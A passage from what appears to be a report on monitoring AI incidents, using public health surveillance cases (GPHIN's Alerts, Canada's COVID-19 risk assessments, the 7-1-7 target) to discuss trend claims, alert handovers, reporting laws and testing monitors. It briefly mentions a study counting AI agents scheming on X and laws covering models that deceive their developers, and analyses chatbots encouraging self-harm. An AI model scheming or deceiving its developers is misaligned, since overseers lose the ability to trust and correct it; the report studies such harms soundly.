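Mengesha and colleagues use a simpler scheme than the six phases. They compare exposure, and harm per unit of exposure, between two periods to see whether each has risen or fallen.

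| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

A harm counts as unclassifiable if either trend is too flat or too uncertain. A harm classed as "mitigating" can still be increasing, because exposure can grow faster than the product improves.

In their main example, they used three steps to estimate how many conversations between American users and chatbots each year end with the chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it.

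1. **Users.** From ChatGPT's user numbers, the American share of them and ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic, they estimated that weekly chatbot users in the United States grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. **Exposure.** They multiplied the users by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for those with explicit signs of suicidal intent in a given week. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
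3. **Harm.** They multiplied the conversations by the share of bad responses, which they derived from OpenAI's published results. They used 60% until July 2025, 20% for August and September, and 8% from October, as newer models became the default.

The table shows the result. The annual totals are theirs, and the split within 2025 is a reconstruction from their user numbers.

| Period | Relevant conversations | Assumed share of bad responses | Harmful conversations |
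|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.3 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.3 million | 8% | 0.3 million |
| **2025 as a whole** | **12.0 million** | **33%** | **4.0 million** |

Harm grew by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell by almost half. The researchers classify the harm as mitigating, with a probability of 58.6%.

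But the number of harmful conversations is just the number of relevant conversations multiplied by the assumed share of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure gives back that assumed share. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore doesn't depend on how many users there were or on any record of people being harmed.

The estimate of 4 million harmful conversations depends on OpenAI's published error rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the test conversations were chosen because they were likely to produce bad answers, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the warning. The true number is therefore probably well below 4 million.

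That alone wouldn't distort the trend. If the tests exaggerated every model's failures tenfold, the estimated harm in both years would be ten times too high, but the ratio would still be right. Mengesha and colleagues make this argument for comparing periods, and it holds when the bias is stable, but nobody knows whether it is stable here. Mengesha and colleagues also applied the 0.15%, which OpenAI published in October 2025 as an initial estimate, to both years. They applied ChatGPT's response rates to all other chatbots, while ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80% to 60%.

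OpenAI's measures of the improvement differ widely. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October 2025 model than from GPT-4o, the older model, whereas a fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%. If the clinicians' figure is right and the October model's failure rate is 8%, GPT-4o's rate would be about 17%. With the other assumptions unchanged, harm per conversation would then have fallen by only about 15% between the two years. This isn't a better estimate, because it mixes results from different tests, but it shows how much the answer depends on the choice of test.

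### What the 58.6% means

The probability comes from a simulation. Mengesha and colleagues gave each estimate a margin of error, a factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A factor of 2 means the true value probably lies between half and double the estimate. The simulation repeatedly drew random values within these margins and classified each result. When the direction of a trend was uncertain, it gave the classifications less weight and moved the difference to "unclassifiable". The final probabilities were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

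The researchers describe the margins as rough estimates, and a different guess changes the answer. Repeating the calculation with other margins, and then with the clinicians' figure, gives approximately these weights:

| Assumption | Mitigating |
|---|---|
| Margin of 1.5 for harm | 79% |
| Margin of 2 for harm, as published | 59% |
| Margin of 3 for harm | 39% |
| Margin of 2, with the clinicians' figure for improvement | 13% |

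In the last case, "unclassifiable" gets about 78%. The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated one from the other. So the 58.6% is not the chance that chatbots have become safer for people in distress.

Under the researchers' own assumptions, harm rose until the summer of 2025 and then fell below its starting level, but the comparison of annual totals shows only an increase. Their estimate implies about 0.3 million harmful conversations in the last three months of 2025, compared with an average of 0.6 million a quarter in 2024. The researchers warn that their method cannot detect a reversal within a period.

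OpenAI's tests, its clinicians' ratings and its estimates from real traffic all suggest that newer versions of ChatGPT respond better. But this evidence covers only one company's product and comes from that company. To find out whether the rate of harmful conversations has fallen across chatbots, outsiders would need to rate random samples of real conversations from each period using the same method.

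### The least a trend claim needs

Different claims need different evidence, and each row of this table also requires everything in the rows above it.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Reported incidents have increased | The same definition, sources and software in both periods, incidents dated by when they happened, and an allowance for late reports |
| Harm has increased | An independent count, or evidence that the share of harms reaching the monitor has stayed about the same |
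| Each use has become more dangerous | Exposure for the same people, places and dates, from a source that was not used to calculate the harm |
| A policy reduced the risk | Enough incidents before and after it, and a comparison with somewhere the policy did not apply |

When some of this information is missing, an analyst can still calculate how much other factors would have to change to explain the increase. In the study of scheming on X, an increase of about 2.9 times remains after accounting for growth in the number of posts that passed screening. People may have used AI agents three times as much at the end of the study as at the beginning, which could explain the remaining increase even if the agents had become no more inclined to scheme.

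A monitor should decline to say whether a risk is growing in any of these cases:

- **There are too few incidents.** Mengesha and colleagues' software abstains when either period has fewer than three matching incidents, which is a low bar. If a count goes from four to eight, chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 39% of the time. For a rise from 40 to 80, it would do so less than once in 1,000 times.
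- **The plausible range is enormous.** The same researchers abstain when experts' estimates of harm or exposure span more than a factor of 100.
- **The trend was an assumption.** Harm calculated from exposure with an assumed rate can't be evidence that the rate has changed.
- **The method changed**, and nobody has applied the new definition, source or language model to the earlier period.
- **A reasonable alternative reverses the answer.** This includes another date for the incidents, another threshold or another proxy for exposure.

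Mengesha and colleagues applied their own advice to investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but only 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and nobody knows how many people the scammers approached. Older surveys suggest that about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to an official body or a consumer organisation. A rise in that share to 7.3% would account for the whole increase in complaints. The researchers thought exposure had probably grown faster than harm, but called the trend unclassifiable.

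This restraint matters because journalists may repeat a confident sentence without its caveats. Early in 2026, a blog post by the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

A monitor that declines to judge whether a risk is growing should name the missing figure and who could supply it. For example, a chatbot company could supply the number of relevant conversations. The monitor can still send alerts about individual incidents, because a regulator can make a company fix a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice without knowing whether such advice is more common than last year.

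## Getting a warning to someone who must act

An alert about a dangerous chatbot is useful only if it reaches someone who can get the chatbot fixed and that person acts. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, news of the outbreak in Wuhan reached the heads of Canada's public health agency within two days, but the agency did not rate the risk as high until mid-March.

### How GPHIN nearly stopped sending Alerts

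GPHIN had almost stopped sending email Alerts by 2019. It sent one that year, compared with between 21 and 61 a year from 2015 to 2018. Those years are a fairer baseline than 2009, the swine flu year, when it sent 887, or 2013, when a new bird flu appeared in China and it sent 198.

*Reports of the Auditor General of Canada to the Parliament of Canada* (2021) link the drop to a change in 2018, when the Public Health Agency of Canada, without telling subscribers, began to require senior managers to approve each Alert. Officials told the auditors that they wanted to make sure managers knew about emerging issues and could respond to them.

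The External Review Panel tried to find out how the change came about but largely failed. Somebody had evidently told staff to pause the Alerts, and the level of approval required had been raised and then lowered at least once, but the panel saw no document showing who had decided this or why. Some of the managers directly in charge of GPHIN could not say what Alerts were for or who received them. Some senior leaders worried that readers would mistake an Alert for the Canadian government's official position on another country's outbreak. That worry was reasonable, but a sentence in the email explaining that it was not an official position could have addressed it.

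The panel also learned of three Alerts that staff recommended but managers did not send. In one case new information had cast doubt on the signal, and in another the local health authorities were already reporting the event. In the third, a director general stopped the Alert and gave no reason.

GPHIN got its first written procedure for Alerts in September or October 2020 (the panel's two reports give different months). The analysts on shift now discuss with the senior epidemiologist whether an event is unusual, serious and likely to spread across borders, and whether the source is credible. They then give a short spoken justification to the director, who decides whether to issue the Alert.

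### What happened to the Wuhan signal

GPHIN never sent an Alert about the new virus. The agency's criteria called for one when an unusual event could have a serious impact or spread. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada points out that the agency could have sent one when the unknown pneumonia first appeared in the news, when the virus left China, or when doctors first suspected cases in Canada. Officials replied that the analysts had not proposed an Alert, and that other international sources had already spread the news by the end of December. Analysts may have stopped proposing Alerts because so few got through, but neither review establishes this.

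The news still moved quickly inside Canada. The table combines the two Canadian reviews with the chronology in the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021). The WHO set up this second panel to review the world's response.

| Date | Canada | WHO and other governments |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | GPHIN's Daily Report carries the news | WHO learns of the outbreak from a bulletin by Wuhan's health commission and from news reports |
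| 1 January 2020 | A GPHIN Special Report reaches the agency's president and the chief public health officer. The president informs the health minister's office and other departments | Taiwan and Hong Kong have announced that they will screen travellers |
| 2 January | The chief public health officer notifies the provinces' chief medical officers | |
| 5 January | | WHO notifies all governments |
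| 15 January | The agency activates its emergency plan | Japan reports a case, two days after Thailand |
| 25 January | Officials announce the first Canadian case | Wuhan has been in lockdown for two days |
| 30 January | | WHO declares an international emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 28 February | The agency still rates the impact as low | WHO raises the global risk to "very high" |
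| 11 March | Canada reaches 100 cases | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |
| 16 March | The agency rates the risk as high, with 401 cases | |

Detection was not the problem. The External Review Panel found no evidence that GPHIN could have detected the outbreak any earlier, and ProMED and the Canadian company BlueDot found it on the same day. GPHIN's analysts later searched their data from the preceding months and concluded that they had missed nothing.

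The missing Alert mattered most to the subscribers abroad, about 520 people at the time of the audit, because they do not get the Daily Report and had to learn of the outbreak from somebody else. Most of them probably did, since ProMED has nearly 80,000 subscribers. The WHO's epidemic intelligence staff saw a news report about the cluster on ProMED, according to Channels TV's *Ten Key Moments in WHO's COVID-19 Response* (2021). So the missing Alert probably did little harm this time. It would have done more harm in an outbreak that only GPHIN had noticed, like the bird flu events that just one system found in the 2010 test.

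### A risk assessment that asked the wrong question

The agency's risk assessments did more damage. Between January and mid-March, its staff produced five rapid assessments, each within 24 hours, using a method still being piloted. In the first four, they rated the impact of the virus as low.

The method estimated the risk at a single point in time and was meant to prompt a more thorough assessment. In January, with hardly any cases in Canada, "low" was a defensible rating of the harm the virus was doing there. But under the agency's guidance, staff were also supposed to assess how likely a pandemic was and what would happen if the disease reached Canada, and the Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that they never did so.

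The minutes of the two main pandemic committees contain little discussion of the low rating. On 12 March, when Canada had 138 confirmed cases, provincial and territorial health officials pressed for aggressive measures, including compulsory quarantine for international travellers. On 15 March the chief public health officer asked for a higher rating. The fifth assessment raised the rating the next day, 75 days after the Special Report had reached the agency's leaders. The number of confirmed cases had almost tripled since 12 March.

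Iain Stewart, the agency's president by the time of the audit, accepted the criticism. He told the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee that the assessments had left out where the pandemic might be heading and that this had affected the rating (*Pandemic Preparedness, Surveillance, and Border Control Measures*, the committee's report).

*Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (Bloodworth, Breton and Gully, 2021) describes a deeper problem in how the Canadian agency divided the work. Each team assessed particular diseases or routes of transmission, so a new disease with an unknown cause might belong to no team, and the agency could lose time deciding who should look at it. The agency had once had a medical officer on call to assess such events at any hour, but it had ended the programme.

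AI harms can go unhandled in the same way, because each office thinks another is responsible. If a bank's chatbot persuades a distressed customer to stop taking a medicine, the financial regulator may consider the incident a health matter, while the medicines regulator may consider it a matter for the bank.

### What Canada changed

Bloodworth and colleagues wanted GPHIN to keep sending early warnings, and accepted that some would prove false. Their main remedy was a new Risk Assessment Office, which would take signals from GPHIN and every other surveillance team, find the right experts, and help the chief public health officer judge the risk. It would also handle events that no team was clearly responsible for. The office would tell analysts what had become of their signals, so that they could inform subscribers. Under the old arrangement, a foreign subscriber might never hear from GPHIN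 that an Alert had turned out to be false.

The panel also made some smaller proposals. GPHIN's products should state how much analysis each event has received. GPHIN's managers should know enough about public health to understand what the system is for. The agency should consider letting GPHIN's manager approve Alerts instead of the director.

The agency did much of this. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Evaluation of the Emergency Preparedness and Response Program* (2025), which covers the period up to March 2024, reports that Alerts are now "early-warning notifications" and that GPHIN has doubled its users to more than 1,700. A new centre coordinates risk assessment and produced 93 weekly threat reports and 14 risk assessments from April 2022 to March 2024. The panel had asked for a daily cycle, and a weekly report may be too slow for a fast outbreak unless staff pass on urgent signals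 separately.

Other reforms lagged. By April 2024, seven of GPHIN's 25 promised improvements were moderately off track, and a new software platform was delayed. GPHIN had spent only 54% of the extra money budgeted for the previous two years. One reason was that the money was temporary, so GPHIN could offer only fixed-term jobs, which made it hard to recruit people with the right skills. Security clearances for the classified intelligence team also took about six months.

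The evaluation also states that GPHIN sent all its notifications on time in 2023–24. That is an improvement on sending almost none, but it doesn't show whether anyone acted on the notifications.

### Governments that had the warning and waited

By 5 January 2020 every government had official notice of the outbreak. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded that most countries still did not respond adequately after the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that the panel called February 2020 a "lost month". Most countries tried to contain the virus only once it had spread substantially at home, according to a summary of the panel's chronology in the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *How an outbreak became a pandemic*.

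Some of the fault lay in the warnings. The WHO told governments that the virus might pass between people, but until 19 January it also kept reporting that there was no definitive evidence of this. A busy official could easily read "no definitive evidence" as "it doesn't spread between people". The WHO's emergency committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the WHO declared an emergency a week later. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the Independent Panel's description of the alert system as "too slow—and too meek". The panel also cautions that the right decisions look more obvious in hindsight than they did to people facing an unknown disease.

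By 1 January, Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced that they would screen travellers, although the public evidence was little more than a city's bulletin and some news stories. Screening for symptoms could not have kept the virus out by itself, because the panel estimates that 17% to 20% of infected people never develop any. But it was an inexpensive precaution that they could drop if the outbreak proved minor.

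Both places had been through SARS, and the Independent Panel notes that many of the countries that contained COVID-19 drew on their experience of earlier epidemics. SARS is also the best-known case of an informal warning getting a quick official response. On 10 February 2003, ProMED published a reader's question about rumours of deaths in Guangzhou, China. The WHO was asking about similar rumours, and the next day China reported about 300 cases and five deaths. The warning didn't stop the epidemic, which had begun the previous November, but it led to an official report that other governments could use.

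High preparedness scores did not predict a good response. In 2018, outside evaluators gave Canada the highest possible score for public health surveillance and praised GPHIN as its cornerstone. The agency changed its rules on Alerts that same year. The Independent Panel found no relation between countries' preparedness rankings and their success against COVID-19. The rankings did not account for political leadership, trust in government or speed.

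### When officials use surveillance

Interviews with officials who worked through the 2009 swine flu pandemic help explain why only some information leads to action. For *The use of syndromic surveillance for decision-making during the H1N1 pandemic*, Chu, Savage and colleagues (2012) conducted 56 interviews at 31 public health organisations in Ontario, Canada. They asked about syndromic surveillance, which tracks early signs of illness such as emergency department visits and school absences. It uses counts rather than news reports, but like news scanning, it is meant to warn officials before laboratory results arrive.

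| Decision | Role of the surveillance data | What else drove the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Opening special flu assessment centres | Emergency department data helped in 16 of 29 interviews | Talks with hospitals and doctors about how busy they were |
| Informing the public and partner organisations | Useful in 23 of 27 | Regular bulletins; requests from the media |
| Running vaccination clinics | Had some influence in 14 of 30, mainly on when to close | Supply of vaccine |
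| Closing schools | Had some influence in 3 of 28 | Guidance from the provincial health ministry |

In the best example, which one epidemiologist described, staff had calculated a normal level of hospital visits and chosen a threshold for opening the assessment centres. When visits passed the threshold, they opened the centres the same day, because the centres were planned and ready. In contrast, some schools had a lot of absent pupils, but this did not lead to closures. More data would not have changed that decision, because the ministry's guidance was against closing schools and officials thought the virus had already spread too widely for closures to help.

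Only 36% of the surveillance systems had a protocol for responding to a warning. Chu and colleagues also cite American research in which health departments tried to verify fewer than 15% of the alerts from such systems. They didn't try to verify the rest because the alerts were obviously false or because they lacked the staff.

The interviews took place about a year after the pandemic's peak, so interviewees may have misremembered what influenced them, and they had reason to speak well of systems they had built. The contrast between the assessment centres and the schools is still persuasive. A warning led to action where the recipients had a decision to make, the power to make it, and an agreed threshold for acting.

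### Who receives reports of AI incidents

Few people have a legal duty to receive warnings about AI, let alone to act on them. The main reporting laws in Europe and the United States are the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| Law | Who must report what | Recipient and deadline | What the public sees | Timetable |
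|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk": serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, "without undue delay" | No duty to publish reports | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants: serious incidents | The national market surveillance authority, within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No duty to publish reports | Original start date August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay for high-risk systems |
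| California SB 53 | Developers of the most computationally intensive models: critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of similarly advanced models: safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Yearly report by the office | Start date 1 January 2027 |

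Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for most systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A monitor should not count on a steady flow of serious-incident reports under Article 73 before then.

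These laws mostly regulate the sender. Article 73 also gives the recipient a deadline, which is unusual. The market surveillance authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall, and must immediately tell the Commission about the incident. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but the law sets no deadline for acting on them.

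All four reporting duties also fall on the company, so they don't cover an outside editor who finds a report of an incident in a newspaper. California's law lets the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but the state may choose whether to review these reports. In the EU, Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. Neither route guarantees the editor an answer by a set date.

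Many AI harms fall outside these laws. The invented pharmacy chatbot from the section on verification told a man to double his dose of a blood thinner. California's definition mainly covers catastrophic harm, injuries that follow the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways, so bad advice that puts one patient in hospital doesn't qualify. In the EU, a pharmacy's customer service chatbot may well not count as high-risk, although the developer of the underlying model might have to report the case under Article 55 if it found out.

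The better recipient is the regulator that licenses pharmacies or medicines, which may have no AI specialists but can put pressure on the chain. An editor should therefore identify the action that would stop the harm, then find out who can order it. For a faulty robotaxi, that is the road safety regulator, and for a voice-cloning scam, it may be the fraud team at the bank about to release the money.

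### Writing the handover down

A monitor and a recipient can settle most of this in a short written agreement before anything goes wrong. The table shows an example agreement between an invented monitor and an invented medicines regulator, along with the weakness in Canada or Ontario that each term addresses.

| Term | Example | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| **Named recipient** | The head of medicines safety, with a named deputy for nights, weekends and holidays. They keep any case with no obvious owner until another team accepts it in writing | A disease of unknown cause might belong to no team |
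| **Response deadline** | For a severe harm, acknowledge within two hours and decide within 24. For others, decide within five working days | The low rating stood for weeks with little discussion |
| **Authority to act** | The recipient may warn pharmacies and ask a company to suspend a function without further approval. Only the chief executive may order a shutdown | Officials had data about schools but followed guidance from above |
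| **Written reasons for inaction** | If the recipient does nothing, they write two or three sentences explaining why and set a date or event for looking again | A director general stopped an Alert without giving a reason |
| **Route around a blocked manager** | After a missed deadline, or if a manager holds back a severe alert, the editor on duty may go to a named board member on either side | Senior approval became compulsory and Alerts nearly ceased |

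The monitor also needs rules for its own staff. For severe harms, the editor on duty should be able to send an alert once a second editor has checked it, telling the manager at the same time rather than waiting for permission. Managers have good reason to worry that a false accusation could hurt a company and bring a lawsuit. The monitor can reduce that risk by stating in the alert how far verification has gone and by sending it first to a few officials rather than the public.

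The message should also include the question that Canada's assessments left out: "What happens if every customer who asks about a missed dose gets this advice, and how many other companies use the same model?" The recipient should have to answer this as well as "How many people has this chatbot harmed?", because the answer to that second question will nearly always be a small number on the first day.

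Suppose the editor on duty has the father's conversation with the pharmacy chatbot at 4 p.m. on a Friday. The monitor's manager wants to wait until Monday, when the lawyer is back, but the editor calls the board member named in the agreement and gets permission to send the alert at 4:40. The head of medicines safety has already left and by 6:40 has not acknowledged the alert, so the monitor's software sends it to the deputy. She replies at 7 p.m. and learns from the pharmacy chain that 300 branches use the chatbot. At 10 a.m. on Saturday she asks the chain to switch off the chatbot's answers about doses, and it agrees.

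She decides against a public warning. She writes that the chain has removed the danger and can contact the customers who asked about doses. She will reconsider if the chain hasn't reached them by Tuesday or if a second patient is found. The editor may think this is too cautious, but now knows what the decision was, who made it and what would change it.

Editors could misuse a route around managers by turning to it whenever they lose an argument. The agreement should restrict it to severe harms, and the board should review each use afterwards. SB 53 offers a partial precedent inside companies. It requires large developers to let employees report certain dangers anonymously, give those employees monthly updates, and pass the reports to the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. That could expose a manager who withholds bad news, but quarterly reporting is far too slow when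 a chatbot is recommending dangerous doses.

Persuading recipients to sign will be harder than drafting the terms. A monitor has no power over a regulator, and a company's lawyers may object to giving written reasons for inaction, which could later be used in court. The monitor could offer to keep the reasons confidential for a year, or accept them by phone and have its editor write them up. If a recipient refuses even to name a contact, the monitor should look for another body that can act. It should also be more willing to warn users directly, since it can't assume that anyone will read its email.

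## Testing whether the monitoring works

Researchers have mostly tested how early outbreak monitors detect events, and have rarely checked whether anyone acted on what the monitors found. In *A Review of Evaluations of Electronic Event-Based Biosurveillance Systems*, Gajewski, Peterson and colleagues (2014) searched for peer-reviewed evaluations of 11 systems with worldwide coverage, including ProMED, GPHIN and HealthMap. They found 20 evaluations and checked which of 17 qualities from US government guidelines each evaluation had assessed.

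Only ten of the 20 evaluations included quantitative measurements. Researchers assessed timeliness for ten of the 11 systems, but data quality for only four and cost for two. Nobody examined stability, which is whether a system works reliably and keeps running. Nine evaluations discussed usefulness, either by citing outbreaks that a system had detected early or by asking users' opinions. None named a public health decision that followed from an alert.

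Gajewski and colleagues left out local systems and unpublished evaluations, so health agencies may have known more than they published. But even 20 years after ProMED began, a minister who asked what such systems had achieved would have received a list of early detections.

### What later studies found

*Social Media and Internet-Based Data in Global Systems for Public Health Surveillance* (Velasco, Agheneza and colleagues, 2014) points out that part of the problem is circular, because agencies hesitate to adopt a system without proof that it works, and researchers can get that proof only from agencies that have adopted it. In the literature up to 2011, Velasco and colleagues found no event-based system in use in a national surveillance programme. The French institute was using several by 2010, so the finding can't be an accurate description of practice, but it suggests that agencies had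 written little about their use of these systems.

Reviews of related kinds of surveillance have found the same gap. Maddah, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Public Health Digital Surveillance Systems for Infectious Disease Prevention*, found eight studies of digital systems at mass gatherings such as the Hajj and the Olympics, only one of which was a proper evaluation. For *Effective surveillance systems for vector-borne diseases in urban settings*, researchers went through more than 20,000 articles but had trouble finding any that covered both the surveillance and the actions taken in response.

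*Syndromic surveillance systems to detect outbreaks of gastroenteritis in high-income countries* reports one exception. A system that tracks school absences led to 85 public health calls, 70 of them about gastroenteritis, and reportedly prevented 67 clusters of cases. That would mean almost every gastroenteritis call stopped an outbreak. Some of those outbreaks would probably have ended anyway, and estimating how many would require a comparison with similar schools that got no call.

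A local system in Ethiopia is a more informative example. *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations* follows signals from herding communities in the Doolo zone through to a response by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), over two years from February 2019.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Signals received | 1,010 |
| Passed a first check | 265 |
| Verified as events | 168 |
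| Assessed for risk | 119 |
| Became alerts | 58 |
| MSF responded | 29 |

MSF responded to half the alerts, and 49 verified events never got a risk assessment. An evaluation that measured only detection would have missed both problems. The table doesn't show what the 29 responses achieved, or whether MSF would have heard about those events some other way.

Martín-Sánchez and colleagues found a simple way to measure part of this at Germany's public health agency. They compared the signals the agency's team reported over about six months with the minutes of a weekly teleconference for state health authorities. Of 223 signals, 27 made it onto the agenda. Nine other international items, a quarter of those discussed, got there by another route. Discussing an item doesn't mean anyone acted on it, but a team monitoring AI incidents could make the same comparison with a regulator's minutes in an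 afternoon.

### Choosing a reference record

An AI monitor has three obvious candidates for a reference record.

| Reference record | Good for testing | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory crash reports | Self-driving vehicles | Countries and vehicles that the rule doesn't cover |
| Court dockets | Invented citations, wrongful decisions, privacy and copyright disputes | Harms with no plaintiff; cases that settle before anyone files |
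| Regulators' files | Recalls, fines, faulty medical software | Confidential cases; harms that belong to no regulator |

Testers should use only the cases from a docket that a court has decided, or list the undecided ones separately. They should also remove events that the monitor was not designed to find, such as the scraped bumpers in California's collision record.

The record used to test the monitor must also not be one of the monitor's sources. The OECD plans to add court rulings to its monitor. Once it does, a test against those rulings will mainly show whether the software can collect them from court websites, and the OECD will need a different record to find out which incidents the monitor misses.

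Official records can also stop being updated. According to Scientific American's *A ‘shadow CDC’ is scrambling to fill gaps in public health data*, an audit found that 38 regularly updated datasets at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, most of them about vaccines, had been on hold since at least spring 2025. Testers should save a dated copy of the record they plan to use.

### Setting the rules before looking

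The testers should write down the test period, the matching rule and the deadline for a detection before anyone compares the two lists. Otherwise they may be tempted to pick the month with the big robotaxi scandal. The period also has to be long enough to collect the signals needed for a precise estimate. In the two-week German test, the larger set of sources had a sensitivity of 80%, but with only 20 signals the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

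The matching rule determines whether an entry in the monitor and an event in the record count as the same event. *An Evaluation Framework for Comparing Epidemic Intelligence Systems* (Arinik, Interdonato and colleagues, 2023) defines a bird flu event as the detection of the virus in a particular host, at a particular place and on a particular date. It compares systems at several levels of detail, because one report may name a town and another only the country. An AI monitor could match on product, harm, place and date. If the rule requires only "a chatbot, in the United States, in March", nearly every event in the record will match an entry in the monitor.

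Late detections need a separate column. In the German test, three more signals appeared in the larger set within the following three months, so its sensitivity was 80% without them and 95% with them. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues left them out of the main figure. The 80% figure is the relevant one for early warning, while the 95% figure is adequate for a historical record of outbreaks.

A single overall figure can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers check a monitor against 120 events from regulators' files in English-speaking and Spanish-speaking countries, and allow it 30 days to detect each one.

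| Language and harm | Events | Found within 30 days | Found later | Never found | Sensitivity at 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, vehicle crashes | 40 | 30 | 4 | 6 | 75% |
| English, wrongly refused credit or benefits | 40 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 20% |
| Spanish, vehicle crashes | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 40% |
| Spanish, wrongly refused credit or benefits | 30 | 0 | 3 | 27 | 0% |
| **All** | **120** | **42** | **17** | **61** | **35%** |

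The 35% depends on the mix of reports the testers used, so it doesn't describe any particular user's situation. The same monitor would have scored 68% if they had used only crash reports. The 40% for Spanish-language crashes is based on ten events, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

None of this measures false alarms. The reference record has gaps, so an alert that doesn't appear in it may still be true. To estimate how many alerts are false, the staff have to follow up a random sample of them, perhaps 100.

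### Estimating the total from two monitors

For many AI harms there is no reference record. The overlap between two monitors then gives a rough idea of how many incidents exist. Suppose monitor A finds n₁ incidents in a year, monitor B finds n₂, and m incidents appear in both. If B's incidents are a fair sample of all incidents, then the share of them that A also found, m / n₂, is an estimate of A's sensitivity. Dividing A's count by that share gives the total:

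total ≈ n₁ / (m / n₂) = n₁ × n₂ / m

Biologists count the fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

The trouble is the fair sample. Take an invented year with 1,000 incidents, of which newspapers cover 400.

| Situation | A finds | B finds | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitors search independently and can reach all 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 30 | 1,000 |
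| Both read the same newspapers | 200 | 150 | 75 | 400 |
| Both read the same newspapers, and B also copies 50 more entries from A | 200 | 200 | 125 | 320 |

When both monitors read the same newspapers, A finds half of the 400 covered incidents, so it also has half of B's 150. The formula then gives 400, the number of incidents the newspapers covered. If the monitors also copy entries from each other, their overlap grows and the estimate falls below 400. A monitor that traces its entries to their original source can remove the copies and bring the estimate back to 400, but cleaning the data can't recover the 600 incidents the newspapers missed.

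Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the editors overlook 25 of the 75 matches, it rises from 400 to 600. It is also too high if the monitors specialise in different countries or harms and so rarely record the same incidents.

When few cases appear in both monitors, the estimate is too unreliable to use. Mengesha and colleagues' search for chatbot and self-harm cases left six in one monitor and three in the other. If one case was in both, the formula gives a total of 18, and if all three were, it gives six. Neither figure estimates the number of harmful conversations, nearly all of which are private.

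The estimate is most useful when the two lists come from sources with little in common, such as a hotline and a news scan. If both monitors rely on news, it is safer to treat the estimate as a probable minimum, and only after someone has checked the matching between the lists.

### The 7-1-7 target

Health agencies have a newer yardstick that covers the whole chain from outbreak to response. Under the 7-1-7 target, proposed in 2021, an agency should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible health authority within one day of detection, and complete the early response within seven days after that. The WHO has since adopted it as a target of its own. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, define the dates:

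- **Emergence** is the day the first linked patient fell ill. For a disease that is always present, it is the day cases rose above a level set in advance.
- **Detection** is the day anyone first recorded the event in any system, even a clinic's paper register.
- **Notification** is the day a public health authority responsible for action first heard of it.
- **Completion of the early response** is the day the last of seven actions was in place. The actions include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and informing the public.

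Bochner and colleagues applied the target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026) covers Liberia after it adopted the target, and *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) does the same for Thailand.

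| | Events | Detected in time | Notified in time | Responded in time | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
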